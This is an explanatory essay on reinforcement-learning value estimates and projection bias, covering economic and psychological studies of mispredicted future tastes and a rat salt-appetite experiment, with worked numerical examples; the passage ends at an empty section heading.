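# Can Learned Value Estimates Represent Preferences the Agent Does Not Currently Hold?

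## What does it mean to hold a preference, and what is a value estimate?

A woman shops for next week's dinners right after a large lunch. She is choosing between ingredients for a beef stew and a green salad, and because she is full, the thought of stew puts her off. On Tuesday evening she will be hungry and will want the stew far more than the salad. She more or less knows this about herself and would say so if asked.

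An agent currently holds a preference if that ranking of outcomes affects its choices in its present condition. Suppose a shopper would choose salad over stew now but will prefer stew on Tuesday. Her preference for stew will affect her choices on Tuesday, but it doesn't affect them now unless she forecasts it or has a habit that reflects it. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how a future preference might affect present choices in people, animals and programs that learn from reward. They all ask whether a learner can have correct values for a condition it is not in, and whether it can act on them.

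*External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory* (Hajdin, 1990) discusses the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's terms for preferences held at, and about, different times. A now-for-now preference is what someone wants now for the present, such as a salad after lunch. A then-for-then preference is what she will want on Tuesday for Tuesday. A now-for-then preference is what she wants now for Tuesday, and it determines what she buys when she shops ahead. It may match the appetite she will have on Tuesday, the one she has today, or, if she is on a diet, neither.

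### Reward, situation and internal state

Here, a reward is how good an outcome is for the agent at the moment it occurs. A value estimate is a learned prediction of the total reward that will follow from a situation or an action. If an agent finds eating stew rewarding, standing at the till with the right ingredients has a high value because stew comes later, even though standing there isn't particularly rewarding.

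The word "state" is confusing because economics and reinforcement learning use it differently. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) follow the economists' usage, in which a person's state is whatever sets her tastes at a given time, including hunger, an addiction built up by past consumption, a shift in mood and pressure from friends. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, the state is usually the circumstances the agent faces, such as its position in a maze or a light that has just come on. Neuroscientists who borrow from both fields need both ideas, so in *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) separate an animal's physiological state from its environmental state.

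The agent's situation, x, is where it is in the outside world. Its internal state, s, is the condition of the agent that changes what it wants. The line between the two is partly a matter of convenience. For example, a programmer can treat a robot's battery charge as part of its situation, and the mathematics remains valid.

### How a learner builds a value estimate

Reinforcement learning gives value an exact definition. The value of a situation x is the reward the agent expects there plus the rewards it expects afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

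V(x) = E[ r(x) + γ r(x′) + γ² r(x″) + … ]

Here r(x) is the reward in situation x, and x′ and x″ are the next two situations. E is the expected value, an average over what might happen. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor of γ.

Suppose getting the stew takes three steps: shopping, cooking and eating. Shopping is a chore with a reward of −1, cooking has a reward of 0, and eating the stew has a reward of 10. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. We calculate the values backwards from the last step. The value of eating is 10. The value of cooking is 0 + 0.9 × 10, which is 9. The value of shopping is −1 + 0.9 × 9, which is 7.1, so the chore is worth doing despite its negative reward.

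That calculation assumed someone who already knew all the rewards. A learner has to find the values from experience, and the most influential method is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the learner adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the situation it has now reached. This sum is slightly better informed than its old estimate for the situation it left. The difference between the two is the prediction error, and the learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure. It can do this before it knows the final outcome because each update uses the estimate for the next situation.

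If all the estimates start at zero and the learner closes half of each gap, the weeks go like this:

| | Shopping | Cooking | Eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After week 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 5.00 |
| After week 2 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| After week 3 | 0.14 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| Correct value | 7.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The estimated value of shopping falls before it rises. For the first two weeks it reflects only the burden of the chore, because the stew's value moves back one step per week. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe such stored values as carrying no content other than value. The number stored for shopping doesn't record that it came from stew, or that the person eating the stew was hungry.

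### One dish, two values

The 10 for eating took for granted that the shopper reaches Tuesday's dinner hungry. To drop that assumption, Loewenstein and colleagues write a person's utility at a given moment as u(c,s), where c is what she consumes and s is her internal state. Utility at a moment is the economists' counterpart of reward. With some invented numbers:

| | Hungry | Full |
|---|---|---|
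| Stew | 10 | 1 |
| Salad | 4 | 3 |

The stew is the same in both columns, but u(stew, hungry) is 10 and u(stew, full) is 1, and its ranking against salad reverses. Rewards that change with the agent's state in this way are called state-dependent.

In the three-step example, these figures give shopping for stew a value of 7.1 and shopping for salad a value of 2.24 if she will be hungry on Tuesday. If she will be full, the values are −0.19 and 1.43, so she should buy the salad. The correct calculation uses her internal state when she eats, not how full she is in the shop. A correct value estimate for buying the stew therefore reflects a preference that she does not currently hold.

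Economists have usually assumed that people predict their future tastes correctly. In the standard model, as Loewenstein and colleagues describe it, a "fully rational" person foresees both how her internal state will change and what she will enjoy once it has. Their own model still assumes that people foresee the change in state, but not its full effect on what they enjoy. Their shopper knows that she will be hungry on Tuesday but underestimates how much difference it will make. They call this error projection bias, in which the forecast falls between her true future taste and her present one.

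Temporal-difference learning, by contrast, starts with no foresight. If the woman always shops full and always eats hungry, her estimates will settle at 7.1 for the stew and 2.24 for the salad, and she will buy the stew. She needs no concept of hunger for this, because her routine is the same each week.

The weakness appears when her routine changes. Suppose she has a long business lunch next Tuesday and will come home full. The stored value of shopping for stew is still 7.1, and it will stay near there until she has eaten stew on a full stomach, probably several times. Millidge and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard theory's assumption that the reward from a given outcome is fixed, when for a living creature it rises and falls with need.

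One obvious fix is to store a separate estimate for each combination of situation and internal state. A learner that is full then keeps its estimates for hungry evenings and can use them on the next one. In this limited sense, it can easily have a learned value for an internal state it is not currently in, provided it has been in that state before. It is harder to estimate values for internal states the learner has never been in, and to make a stored value affect a choice made in a different state.

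### Prediction, use and sharing

The word "represent" is ambiguous in the claim that an agent can represent a preference it does not hold. It might mean that the agent computes the preference correctly (prediction), takes it into account in a present choice (use), or is motivated by it as its own (sharing).

A program can predict a preference correctly without using that prediction when it chooses. For example, a simulated shopper might store the four numbers above and a variable recording whether it is hungry or full. To choose a dish, it looks up the column for its present internal state and picks the dish with the larger number. An engineer who queries the "hungry" column always gets the right ranking, so the program is a perfect predictor. But when it shops after lunch, it always buys salad, because it reads the "full" column even though it will be hungry at dinner. Changing one line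 of code so that it reads the column for the internal state expected at dinner would fix this without changing the stored numbers.

People can fail in the same way. The woman in the shop may say, sincerely and correctly, that she will want stew on Tuesday, and still put the salad in her basket. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare's early work took for granted a view going back to David Hume, that a person can sincerely accept a purely factual statement without any accompanying desire. On that view her choice is not puzzling, because "I will want stew on Tuesday" looks like a factual statement about a desire. It is disputed whether facts about one's own later desires are as motivationally inert as other facts, but since a person can predict a preference without being moved by it, predicting a preference is different from holding one.

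People often act on preferences they don't share. A caterer who has just eaten can still cook a heavy meal well for hungry guests. The guests' preferences guide every decision in the kitchen, but only because the caterer wants something else, such as the fee or a good reputation. Without that further aim, the guests' preferences would no longer affect the cooking. Similarly, a shopper might buy stew for Tuesday out of prudence while finding it unappetising now. Or the prospect of eating it on Tuesday might appeal to her now for its own sake, in which case she shares her Tuesday self's preference. She buys the same groceries either way. We could tell the two cases apart by seeing what she does when prudence no longer gives her a reason to buy the stew, but that is hard to arrange for most agents, including most animals.

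Sharing can also occur without any prediction. Suppose the woman had skipped lunch. She would want stew while shopping, buy it, and be glad of it on Tuesday, without having forecast anything. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss the folk wisdom that people who shop hungry buy too much, noting that these shoppers act as if their later taste for food will match their present hunger. When their later hunger does match, this habit leads them to buy the right food. A good choice is evidence of foresight only if the agent's internal state when choosing differed from its state when eating.

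### Revaluation and anticipation

Responding to a change that has happened is also different from providing for one that has not. Revaluation is a change in how an agent treats a cue or an action after its internal state changes, without new experience of the outcome. The online essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes the standard test, which is to change an animal's bodily condition, such as its level of hunger, and see whether its behaviour takes the change into account. The essay gives an example of failure from the author's own children, who get grumpy rather than hungry after skipping a meal and are astonished at the first bite to find how much they were craving food.

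The shopper needs anticipation, because she has to value an outcome for a future internal state while her body is in a different one.

An agent could revalue rewards perfectly as its condition changes and still be unable to anticipate those changes. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) models the pull of a reward cue by adjusting its learned value with a factor that tracks the animal's bodily condition. Appetite pushes the factor above one and satiety pushes it below. When the condition is the same in training and in testing, the factor equals one and the model reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning. A mechanism like this can restore the appeal of stew as soon as hunger returns, with no relearning, but the factor reflects only the current condition. If the shopper had only this mechanism, stew would appeal to her less after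 lunch, so she would buy the salad, and on Tuesday evening she would want the stew again. The same limitation applies to a learner that stores separate values for each kind of reward and weights them by its current needs, as in the model of Millidge and colleagues.

An agent can look ahead to a future situation x without looking ahead to its future internal state s, and the technical vocabulary can hide this. Dayan and Berridge contrast two ways of arriving at a value. Model-free methods, such as temporal-difference learning, are retrospective because they rely on stored totals from past experience, which do not change with the internal state, at least until new experience corrects them. Model-based methods are prospective because they use an internal map of what leads to what to work out the consequences of an action before taking it. However, "prospective" here refers to situations. A shopper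 might trace each step from till to kitchen to table and still judge the stew she will eat there by how hungry she is now.

Experimenters test revaluation by changing the animal's internal state and then observing what it does. In a test of anticipation, the animal must choose before its state changes, and its present state must favour the option that will be wrong after the change.

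## How far do people misjudge what they will want in another state?

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) reports a test of this kind on 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The experimenters promised each person a free snack in a week's time and asked which one they would want. The options were fruit (apples or bananas) and junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). Half the people chose right after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most of them were hungry. Within each half, 50 people expected to get the snack after lunch and 50 late in the afternoon, which made four groups. A week later the experimenters came back at the promised time and let everyone take any snack, regardless of what they had chosen before.

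| When ordering | At delivery | Ordered junk food | Took junk food on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the rates at which Read and van Leeuwen report people changing their minds.)

People who expected to be hungry at delivery ordered more junk food than people who expected to be full, so they took their future hunger into account. But their hunger when ordering also affected their choices. Among those who would be full at delivery, 42% of the people who ordered hungry chose junk food, against 26% of those who ordered full. Being hungry at five o'clock one afternoon barely predicts how hungry you will be after lunch a week later, so it shouldn't have affected the order.

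### Projection bias as a formula

Loewenstein and colleagues built their model of projection bias around results like these. Let s be the state a person will be in and s′ the state she is in now. Her prediction of how much she will enjoy c is

ũ(c,s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c,s) + α u(c,s′)

The strength of the bias, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 she predicts her future taste correctly, and at 1 she expects it to be the same as today's.

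The shopper is full now but will be hungry on Tuesday. If α is 0.4, she expects Tuesday's stew (worth 10 when hungry, 1 when full) to be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the salad (worth 4 when hungry, 3 when full) to be worth 3.6. She underrates the stew by more than a third but still buys it. She would switch to the salad only if α were above 0.75. A biased forecast can therefore leave the choice unchanged, and the bias shows up in choices only when people are fairly close to indifferent.

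The shopper correctly predicts that stew will appeal to her more on Tuesday, but she expects a rise of 5.4 points when the true rise is 9. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that in nearly all the evidence on mispredicted tastes, people predict the direction of the change correctly but underestimate its size.

They also admit that a single α is too simple. It would make someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine equally bad at imagining thirst and imagining addiction. It also rules out full people predicting hunger well while hungry people predict fullness badly.

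### Working out α from the snacks

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of the two groups whose hunger was the same at both times as true preferences. On that reading, 78% of people want junk food when hungry and 26% want it when full, a difference of 52 points. Of the hungry people ordering for a time when they would be full, 26% should have chosen junk food, but 42% did. The error is 16 points, so α, the error as a share of the 52-point difference, is 16/52, or about 0.31. Of the full people ordering for a hungry afternoon, 78% should have chosen junk food, but only 56% did. That error is 22 points, so α is 22/52, or about 0.42.

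These figures are rough because the formula describes how much people enjoy things, while a percentage only counts how many made a given choice. Someone who would take a Mars bar in any condition adds nothing to the 52 points, however much his enjoyment varies with hunger. A common correction is to convert each percentage into log-odds, which estimate the underlying strength of preference. Recalculating this way gives 0.31 and 0.44, so the correction hardly matters here. Sampling error matters more. With 50 people in a group, each percentage has a standard error of six or seven points, so the gap between 0.31 and 0.42 could easily be noise. Read and van Leeuwen found no statistical sign that one direction was harder to predict than the other.

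A bigger problem is that all four groups took more junk food on the day than they had ordered, as the last column of the table shows. Even among people who were hungry both times, the share rose from 78% to 92%. Projection bias can't explain that rise, because their state hadn't changed. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the shift towards junk food to a lack of self-control rather than a lack of foresight, since people order fruit for next week intending to eat better and then give in on the day.

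If we took the choices on the day as the true preferences instead, the formula would fail. Of the full people ordering for a hungry afternoon, 56% chose junk food. That is below both the 88% who took it when that afternoon came and the 70% who took it when full both times. A blend of two numbers has to lie between them, so no α from 0 to 1 fits. The estimates of 0.31 and 0.42 depend on comparing orders only with other orders.

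### Hot and cold states

Bodily and emotional states such as hunger, pain, fear, craving and sexual arousal can temporarily dominate a person's choices. Psychologists call someone in such a state "hot" and someone who is calm "cold". The hot-cold empathy gap is the difficulty people in one state have predicting what they would want in the other. It overlaps with projection bias, which also covers slow changes, such as getting used to a higher salary.

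Most experiments have looked at how people in a "cold" state, without a feeling such as curiosity or pain, predict what they will want in a "hot" state, when they have that feeling. Read and van Leeuwen describe one by Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto (1998), who offered people either a chocolate bar or the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Some people chose before trying the quiz and others chose afterwards, when they had become curious. Those who chose before the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate. In another experiment, by Read and Loewenstein, people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt.

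The people in the ice water study may simply not have known what the ice water felt like. The snack study is stronger evidence because everyone in it had been hungry late in the afternoon hundreds of times and still misjudged what they would want.

Predictions in the opposite direction, from hot to cold, are rarer in the laboratory. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people spend little time in hot states and seldom plan ahead while in them, but think that people do mispredict in this direction outside the laboratory, when they marry in a passion and can't foresee what life will be like once the passion has cooled.

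Craving matters most in practice, because a person who underestimates it may start a habit that she can't easily stop. Loewenstein and colleagues use the model to predict the behaviour of a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to quit after graduation. She isn't addicted yet, so α pulls her forecast of later craving towards her present lack of it. By graduation she craves cigarettes and has changed her plan. For evidence on craving, they cite work on heroin users by Giordano and colleagues (2001). Badger and colleagues (2007) later found that craving at the moment of choice affected how much people valued both present and future opioids.

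### Tiredness and unpleasant work

Work is convenient to study because experimenters can deliberately tire people and pay them for what they do. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used this in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* to separate the two errors that the snack study mixes together. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes immediately and sometimes on later dates.

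When the work was to start immediately, participants chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks than they chose for any future date. Economists call this present bias. The usual model multiplies the value of everything that happens later by a factor β, where a β of 1 means no present bias. Augenblick and Rabin estimate β at 0.83.

Researchers tested for projection bias by comparing choices people made just after working with choices they made at other times. People signed up for 4 to 12% fewer tasks on a future date when they had just finished a batch. Both kinds of choice concern later work, so the extra weight people give to the present cancels out. The remaining difference is that tired people plan as if they will still be tired on the future date.

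That effect is measured as a percentage of tasks and looks small next to the snack results, whereas α measures the error relative to how much tiredness actually changes people's willingness to work. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) reports that Augenblick and Rabin's estimates of α range from 0.27 to 0.53. The range is wide because the estimates depend on strong assumptions about how fast the cost of effort rises, and Augenblick and Rabin themselves advise treating them with caution.

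Another plausible explanation is that people who have just done some transcription sign up for less because they have learned how boring it is, which would not be a bias. An economist proposed a way to address this in a trial registered with the American Economic Association's register of planned experiments (AEA RCT Registry, 2019). Every participant works in two sessions before deciding about a third. Half do a little work and then a lot, and the other half do the reverse. By the time they decide, they have all done the same amount of work and had the same chance to learn, but those who have just finished the heavy session are more tired. The entry is a plan, so it contains no estimate to compare with the others.

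Misjudging tiredness doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Kaufmann (2021), *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, presents a theoretical model in which a rested person plans to do more work than she will later want to do. If she has one task with diminishing returns, she still stops at the right time, because she only has to judge whether the next bit of work is worth doing in her present condition. But if she has several tasks, she does the urgent but unimportant ones first, wrongly expecting to have enough energy left for the important ones.

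### Buying for today's weather

If present feelings affect forecasts, they should also affect what people buy. The most careful estimate comes from Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), who studied catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing. Customers ordered more winter clothes when the weather was cold, though a coat lasts for years and one cold morning is very weak evidence about future winters. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch give the resulting estimates of α as 0.31 to 0.50, close to the range from transcription tasks.

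Busse and colleagues (2015) similarly found that people were more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day than on an overcast or rainy one. *Time's Influence*, a review by Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2025), reports that solar panels and outdoor cinema tickets sold better in sunshine, and that land in districts with a heating system sold for more on cold days.

Loewenstein and colleagues had already explained why such errors might lead people to buy too much. Suppose a convertible would give a buyer 10 units of enjoyment on an average day, 15 on a sunny day and 5 on a dull one. It lasts 100 days and costs the equivalent of 1,100 units. She shouldn't buy it, because it is worth only 1,000 to her. With α at 0.4, though, she values it at 800 on a dull day and 1,200 on a sunny one, so she passes it up on dull days but buys it on the first sunny one.

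At a price of 900 she would make the opposite mistake and wrongly refuse the car on a dull day. But she can come back tomorrow and buy it. Returning a car is much harder, so when people have many chances to buy, the mistakes that last are mostly purchases they should not have made.

The field evidence may have explanations other than buyers misjudging what they will want, a problem the laboratory studies mostly avoid. A sunny day draws attention to the folding roof, and buyers may give it too much weight simply because they notice it, an effect psychologists call salience. This can happen without any belief about how they will feel in November. Gülüm Taş and colleagues say that salience is often hard to distinguish from misjudging future wants, and they cite the car study as one example. Sunny days are also better for test drives, which could explain some of the purchases.

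Changes of mind give limited evidence that people misjudge what they will want. Chang, Huang and Wang (2018) found that people in China bought more health insurance on days with heavy air pollution, and were more likely to cancel during the cooling-off period if the pollution then dropped. This suggests that at least some buyers had made a mistake by their own standards. The cancellations don't show what kind of mistake it was, because clean air changes both how people feel and what they notice.

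Some field evidence has also failed to hold up. Acland and Levy (2015) studied projection bias and habit formation in gym-goers. According to Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, März (2019) reanalysed the data and found that the habit formation disappeared when estimated properly. People can only underestimate a change in taste if their taste does change, so this result leaves little for projection bias to explain.

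### Getting used to illness

Hunger and weather pass within days, but illness can permanently change what a person wants, and people seem to be too gloomy when they predict what living with one would be like. Loewenstein and colleagues cite Sackett and Torrance (1978), who asked people to rate life on chronic dialysis from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated it 0.56, while people who weren't patients rated it 0.39.

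In the model, the outcome is being on dialysis and the internal state is how accustomed a person is to it. The healthy person imagines dialysis partly as it would feel on the first day. We can't work out α from these two numbers, because we would also need to know how bad dialysis is for someone who hasn't adapted to it at all.

Because patients may differ from other people in many ways, Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) followed the same people over time instead of comparing the two groups. They asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with and without a transplant, and followed up a year later. Those who got a kidney were worse off than they had predicted, while those who didn't were better off than they had predicted. Both groups had overestimated how much the outcome would matter to them, which is consistent with underestimating how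 much they would get used to it. Sieff, Dawes and Loewenstein (1999) found similar errors among people taking HIV tests.

Loewenstein and colleagues report that the difference between patients' and healthy people's ratings grew when Baron and colleagues made the scales more precise. This is evidence against the explanation that patients just use the scale differently. Someone who has been seriously ill might rate a life 0.8 that a healthy person would rate 0.6, even if they agree about what that life is like. If this explained the difference, a more precise scale should shrink it.

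Another possible explanation is the focusing illusion, in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. People asked about dialysis may think only about the machine and forget that a patient still has friends, meals and television. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003) tried several ways of getting healthy people to think about the rest of a patient's life. If the illusion were the cause, this should have raised their estimates of patients' quality of life, but the estimates fell.

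The same researchers had more success when they got healthy people to think carefully about adaptation, which in some cases brought their estimates closer to what patients report. This is one of the few attempts to correct the bias that is supported by data. It is also fairly good evidence that the bias comes from overlooking adaptation. Hints about the answer the experimenter wanted probably don't explain the result, because the prompts about the rest of a patient's life gave much the same hint and didn't work.

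The claim that people always underestimate change has exceptions. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise, which people expect to get used to but which tends to irritate them more over time, so they get the direction of the change wrong too. Read and van Leeuwen describe another exception, in which people expect their tastes to change more than they do, which would need an α below zero. Kahneman and Snell found that people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same food or music, and Read and Loewenstein (1995) found that people choosing snacks in advance wanted more variety than they did when the time came.

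Medicine also has a counterexample. Gülüm Taş and colleagues describe a study by Peeters and colleagues (2012) in which people with new disabilities expected to adapt better than they did. Perhaps healthy people underrate adaptation, while people who have just become disabled have heard a lot about it and hope for more than they get. Whatever the explanation, α looks more like a summary of a common pattern than a constant of human psychology.

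### Guessing what other people want

Predicting what someone else wants is similar to predicting what you would want in another state, and people seem to make a similar mistake in both. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave coffee mugs to some participants (owners) and not to others (buyers). On average, owners wanted $6.37 to part with a mug, while buyers would pay only $1.85. The experimenters then offered rewards for guessing the other group's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. The earlier formula gives an α of about 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for buyers. These estimates come from prices, so they avoid the difficulty with percentages of people.

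In an experiment by Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), people read about three hikers lost in the woods and said whether hunger or thirst would be worse. Those who had just done at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise were more likely to say thirst.

If you know nothing about someone, it is rational to use your own reaction as evidence of theirs. Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1989 against the whole literature on people who overestimate how many others agree with them. An experiment that answers him has to give people better evidence than their present feelings and test whether they use it.

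Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch tested this with 1,566 participants recruited online. The task was to count how often a given symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters, and each round took about 75 seconds. One group, the workers, did either 5 rounds (fresh workers) or 20 (tired workers) and then stated how many more they would do for a bonus. The bonus was $2 for fresh workers and $3 for tired ones, and the rules gave them an incentive to answer honestly. Fresh workers were willing to do 10.6 rounds per dollar and tired workers 6.8.

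A second group, the predictors, did 20 rounds themselves and guessed the workers' answers at different points along the way. They earned 50 cents for each guess within five rounds of the actual answer.

| Predictor when guessing | Workers | Average guess (rounds per dollar) | Truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | 10.8 | 10.6 | 2% too high |
| Tired | Tired | 6.7 | 6.8 | 2% too low |
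| Fresh | Tired | 10.2 | 6.8 | 50% too high |
| Tired | Fresh | 8.4 | 10.6 | 21% too low |

(The last two rows show only people's first guesses, since an earlier guess might have influenced a later one.)

Predictors did very well when they were in the same condition as the people they were predicting, and badly otherwise. Projection probably explains only part of the 50% error, because fresh predictors hadn't yet done 20 rounds and may not have known how tedious the task gets. Assuming projection is equally strong in both directions, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest that about 21 of the 50 points come from projection and the other 29 from ignorance of the task.

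The tired predictors don't have that excuse, because they had been fresh themselves less than half an hour earlier. The most convincing result comes from people who guessed about fresh workers twice. Their first guesses, made while they were fresh, were accurate. After 15 more rounds they guessed again about the same workers and lowered their estimates by 19%, though they had learned nothing new about how fresh people feel. The number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by about a quarter. Dawes's defence doesn't cover this case, because a rational person using herself as evidence would have kept using how she had felt when fresh.

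The percentages in the table are errors relative to the true answer, not values of α. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also estimate the weight that predictors put on their own present willingness to work, which is closer to α. This weight is 0.23 if each extra round is as burdensome as the last, and 0.41 if the total burden grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also asked 298 fresh workers to predict their own answers after 20 rounds. The workers expected to be willing to do 22.1 more rounds for $3 but were actually willing to do 17.0, an overestimate of about 30%. Fresh workers made a larger error, 50%, when predicting other people's answers. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch take this difference as tentative evidence that people predict themselves better than they predict others.

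I would treat the 30% with some suspicion.

Other workers did the same 20 rounds without making a forecast first and were willing to do 20.4 more. The forecast of 22.1 is only 8% above that, a difference well within sampling error. Forecasting seems to have made people less willing to work, though nobody has established why, and this may explain much of the 30%.

Not every experiment in which people make guesses about others finds projection. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) gave participants a "type" at random, drawn from one of two possible pools, and asked them to guess another participant's type. A participant's own type was a clue to which pool was in use, so a rational person would lean a little towards guessing that others shared it. There was little sign that participants leaned too far, and between 50 and 70% ignored the clue altogether. This result is compatible with the one on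 tiredness if people project what they feel rather than anything that is true of them, since tiredness is a feeling and an arbitrary label is not.

The stakes can be much higher than a 50-cent bonus. Gülüm Taş and colleagues cite Moorman and colleagues (2009), who asked elderly people what treatment their partners would want at the end of life. Their answers were based heavily on what they wanted for themselves, and often differed greatly from what their partners wanted.

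### How much evidence there is, and what helps

Research on projection bias is thin for such a well-known idea. For their survey in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Gülüm Taş and colleagues searched two large databases in February 2024. They found 94 records on projection bias, 60 after removing duplicates, and read 48 in full. Only 18 qualified as empirical studies of the bias in decisions over time, compared with 78 for present bias under the same procedure. The search covered only peer-reviewed articles in English that used particular terms, so it certainly missed relevant work, some of it under other names. Their main criticism is that many of the studies can't separate projection bias from salience and other influences.

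The estimates of α for snacks, mugs, winter clothes and transcription agree surprisingly well, all falling between about 0.3 and 0.5. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the individual ranges are wide and each estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Still, people usually seem to make more than half of the adjustment they should, at least for ordinary states they know well. There is no comparable estimate for intense craving or severe pain.

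There is even less evidence on remedies. According to Gülüm Taş and colleagues, the most common proposal is to make people wait before a decision becomes final, and it still needs testing in different settings. Other proposals, such as warning people about the bias or giving them more information, are mostly general suggestions. The counting experiment gives some reason to doubt that information is enough, because the people making predictions had experienced both conditions, knew they would have to predict both, and stood to gain from predicting accurately.

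Making the forecast in the matching state did work in that experiment. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest that a manager who wants to know how a tired team will respond to a bonus should make the estimate when tired. This is easy to arrange for fatigue or hunger but impossible for old age. Loewenstein and colleagues mention a simpler approach, which many shoppers already follow. A shopper who knows that she always buys too much when hungry may still misjudge each item as she picks it up, but she can eat before she goes.

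## Can an animal want something it has only known as unpleasant?

The office workers who misjudged their own snack choices had felt afternoon hunger many times before. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave rats a bodily need they had never felt, then observed how the rats responded to a signal for something they had only ever found disgusting.

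### The salt experiment

The researchers fitted each of 12 rats with a thin tube to squirt liquid into its mouth. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of the chamber wall with a sound. After eight seconds it withdrew, and the tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. A different lever, on the opposite wall and with its own sound, came before a squirt of sugar water. No liquid followed a control lever.

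The rats received the squirts no matter what they did, so their learning was Pavlovian, which means they learned that one event predicts another. In instrumental learning, the animal's own action brings about the outcome.

The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They ignored the control lever and turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them one night with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. Laboratory rats normally never run short of salt, so the craving they had the next day was new to them.

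For the crucial test, the researchers showed the levers but kept the tube dry. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever had even come out. None of them had tasted the strong salt water since the injection, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. (The change was instant in the sense that it showed at first sight of the lever. The drugs had been working since the night before.)

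The other levers served as controls. The rats treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them restless or more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats see a metal lever as worth approaching, but that wouldn't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

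Later that day the researchers turned the tube back on, and the rats now enjoyed the salt water. They then had free access to salt for five days, which restored their normal balance. When they saw the lever again, they were much less attracted to it and partly returned to avoiding it.

### What a stored value predicts

Temporal-difference learning wrongly predicts that the rat will keep away from the lever after the injection. If the squirt of salt has a reward of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the lever's learned value settles at −9, and the injection doesn't change it.

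The test itself couldn't have corrected the lever's value. Each time the lever appears without a squirt, the learner receives a reward of 0. If it closes half the gap between the lever's value and that reward each time, the value goes from −9 to −4.5 and then to −2.25. The value approaches 0 but never becomes positive, so a rat that learned this way might lose its fear of the lever but would not start to chew it.

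A learner with a separate estimate for each internal state does slightly better. It has never experienced salt need, so it has not learned a value for the lever in that state. If unlearned values start at zero, the rat should be indifferent to the lever.

The test after recovery is also hard to explain with a single stored value. The rats' most recent squirts of strong salt water had been pleasant, which should have raised the lever's value, yet they liked the lever less than they had five days before. Separate estimates for each state would explain this reversal, but not the rats' original attraction to the lever.

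All this assumes that the rats had never been short of salt before. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivational circuits for lessons about controlling AI, has questioned that assumption. Rats may run slightly short of salt now and then, and their feed tastes faintly of it, so they could have learned a general rule that salt is good when they are short of it. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it is worth checking.

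### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking", which people conflate in ordinary speech. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or its cue on attention and movement, which he also calls incentive salience. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward itself. Researchers measure "liking" in rats by filming the animals' faces in slow motion. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at pleasant tastes, and gape at nasty ones.

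Both changed in the salt experiment. When the tube came back on, the salt water drew about 40 times as many "liking" reactions as on any earlier day, and less than half as many signs of disgust. More than 80% of the rats had shown some "liking" reactions to the lever alone, before they had tasted anything. Tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive.

Earlier experiments showed that rats short of salt will return to a place where they once found it, or drink more of a flavour that once came with it. Robinson and Berridge point out that those rats might only have been trying to end their distress. Their own rats nibbled a lever that wasn't salty and had never delivered relief, which looks much more like attraction.

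How much an animal wants something can also change separately from how much it enjoys it. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) temporarily shut down the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in motivation, in rats with a salt appetite. The rats drank less salt water, but their licking pattern suggested that they enjoyed it as much as before and were only less driven to get it.

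### Rats that had to taste first

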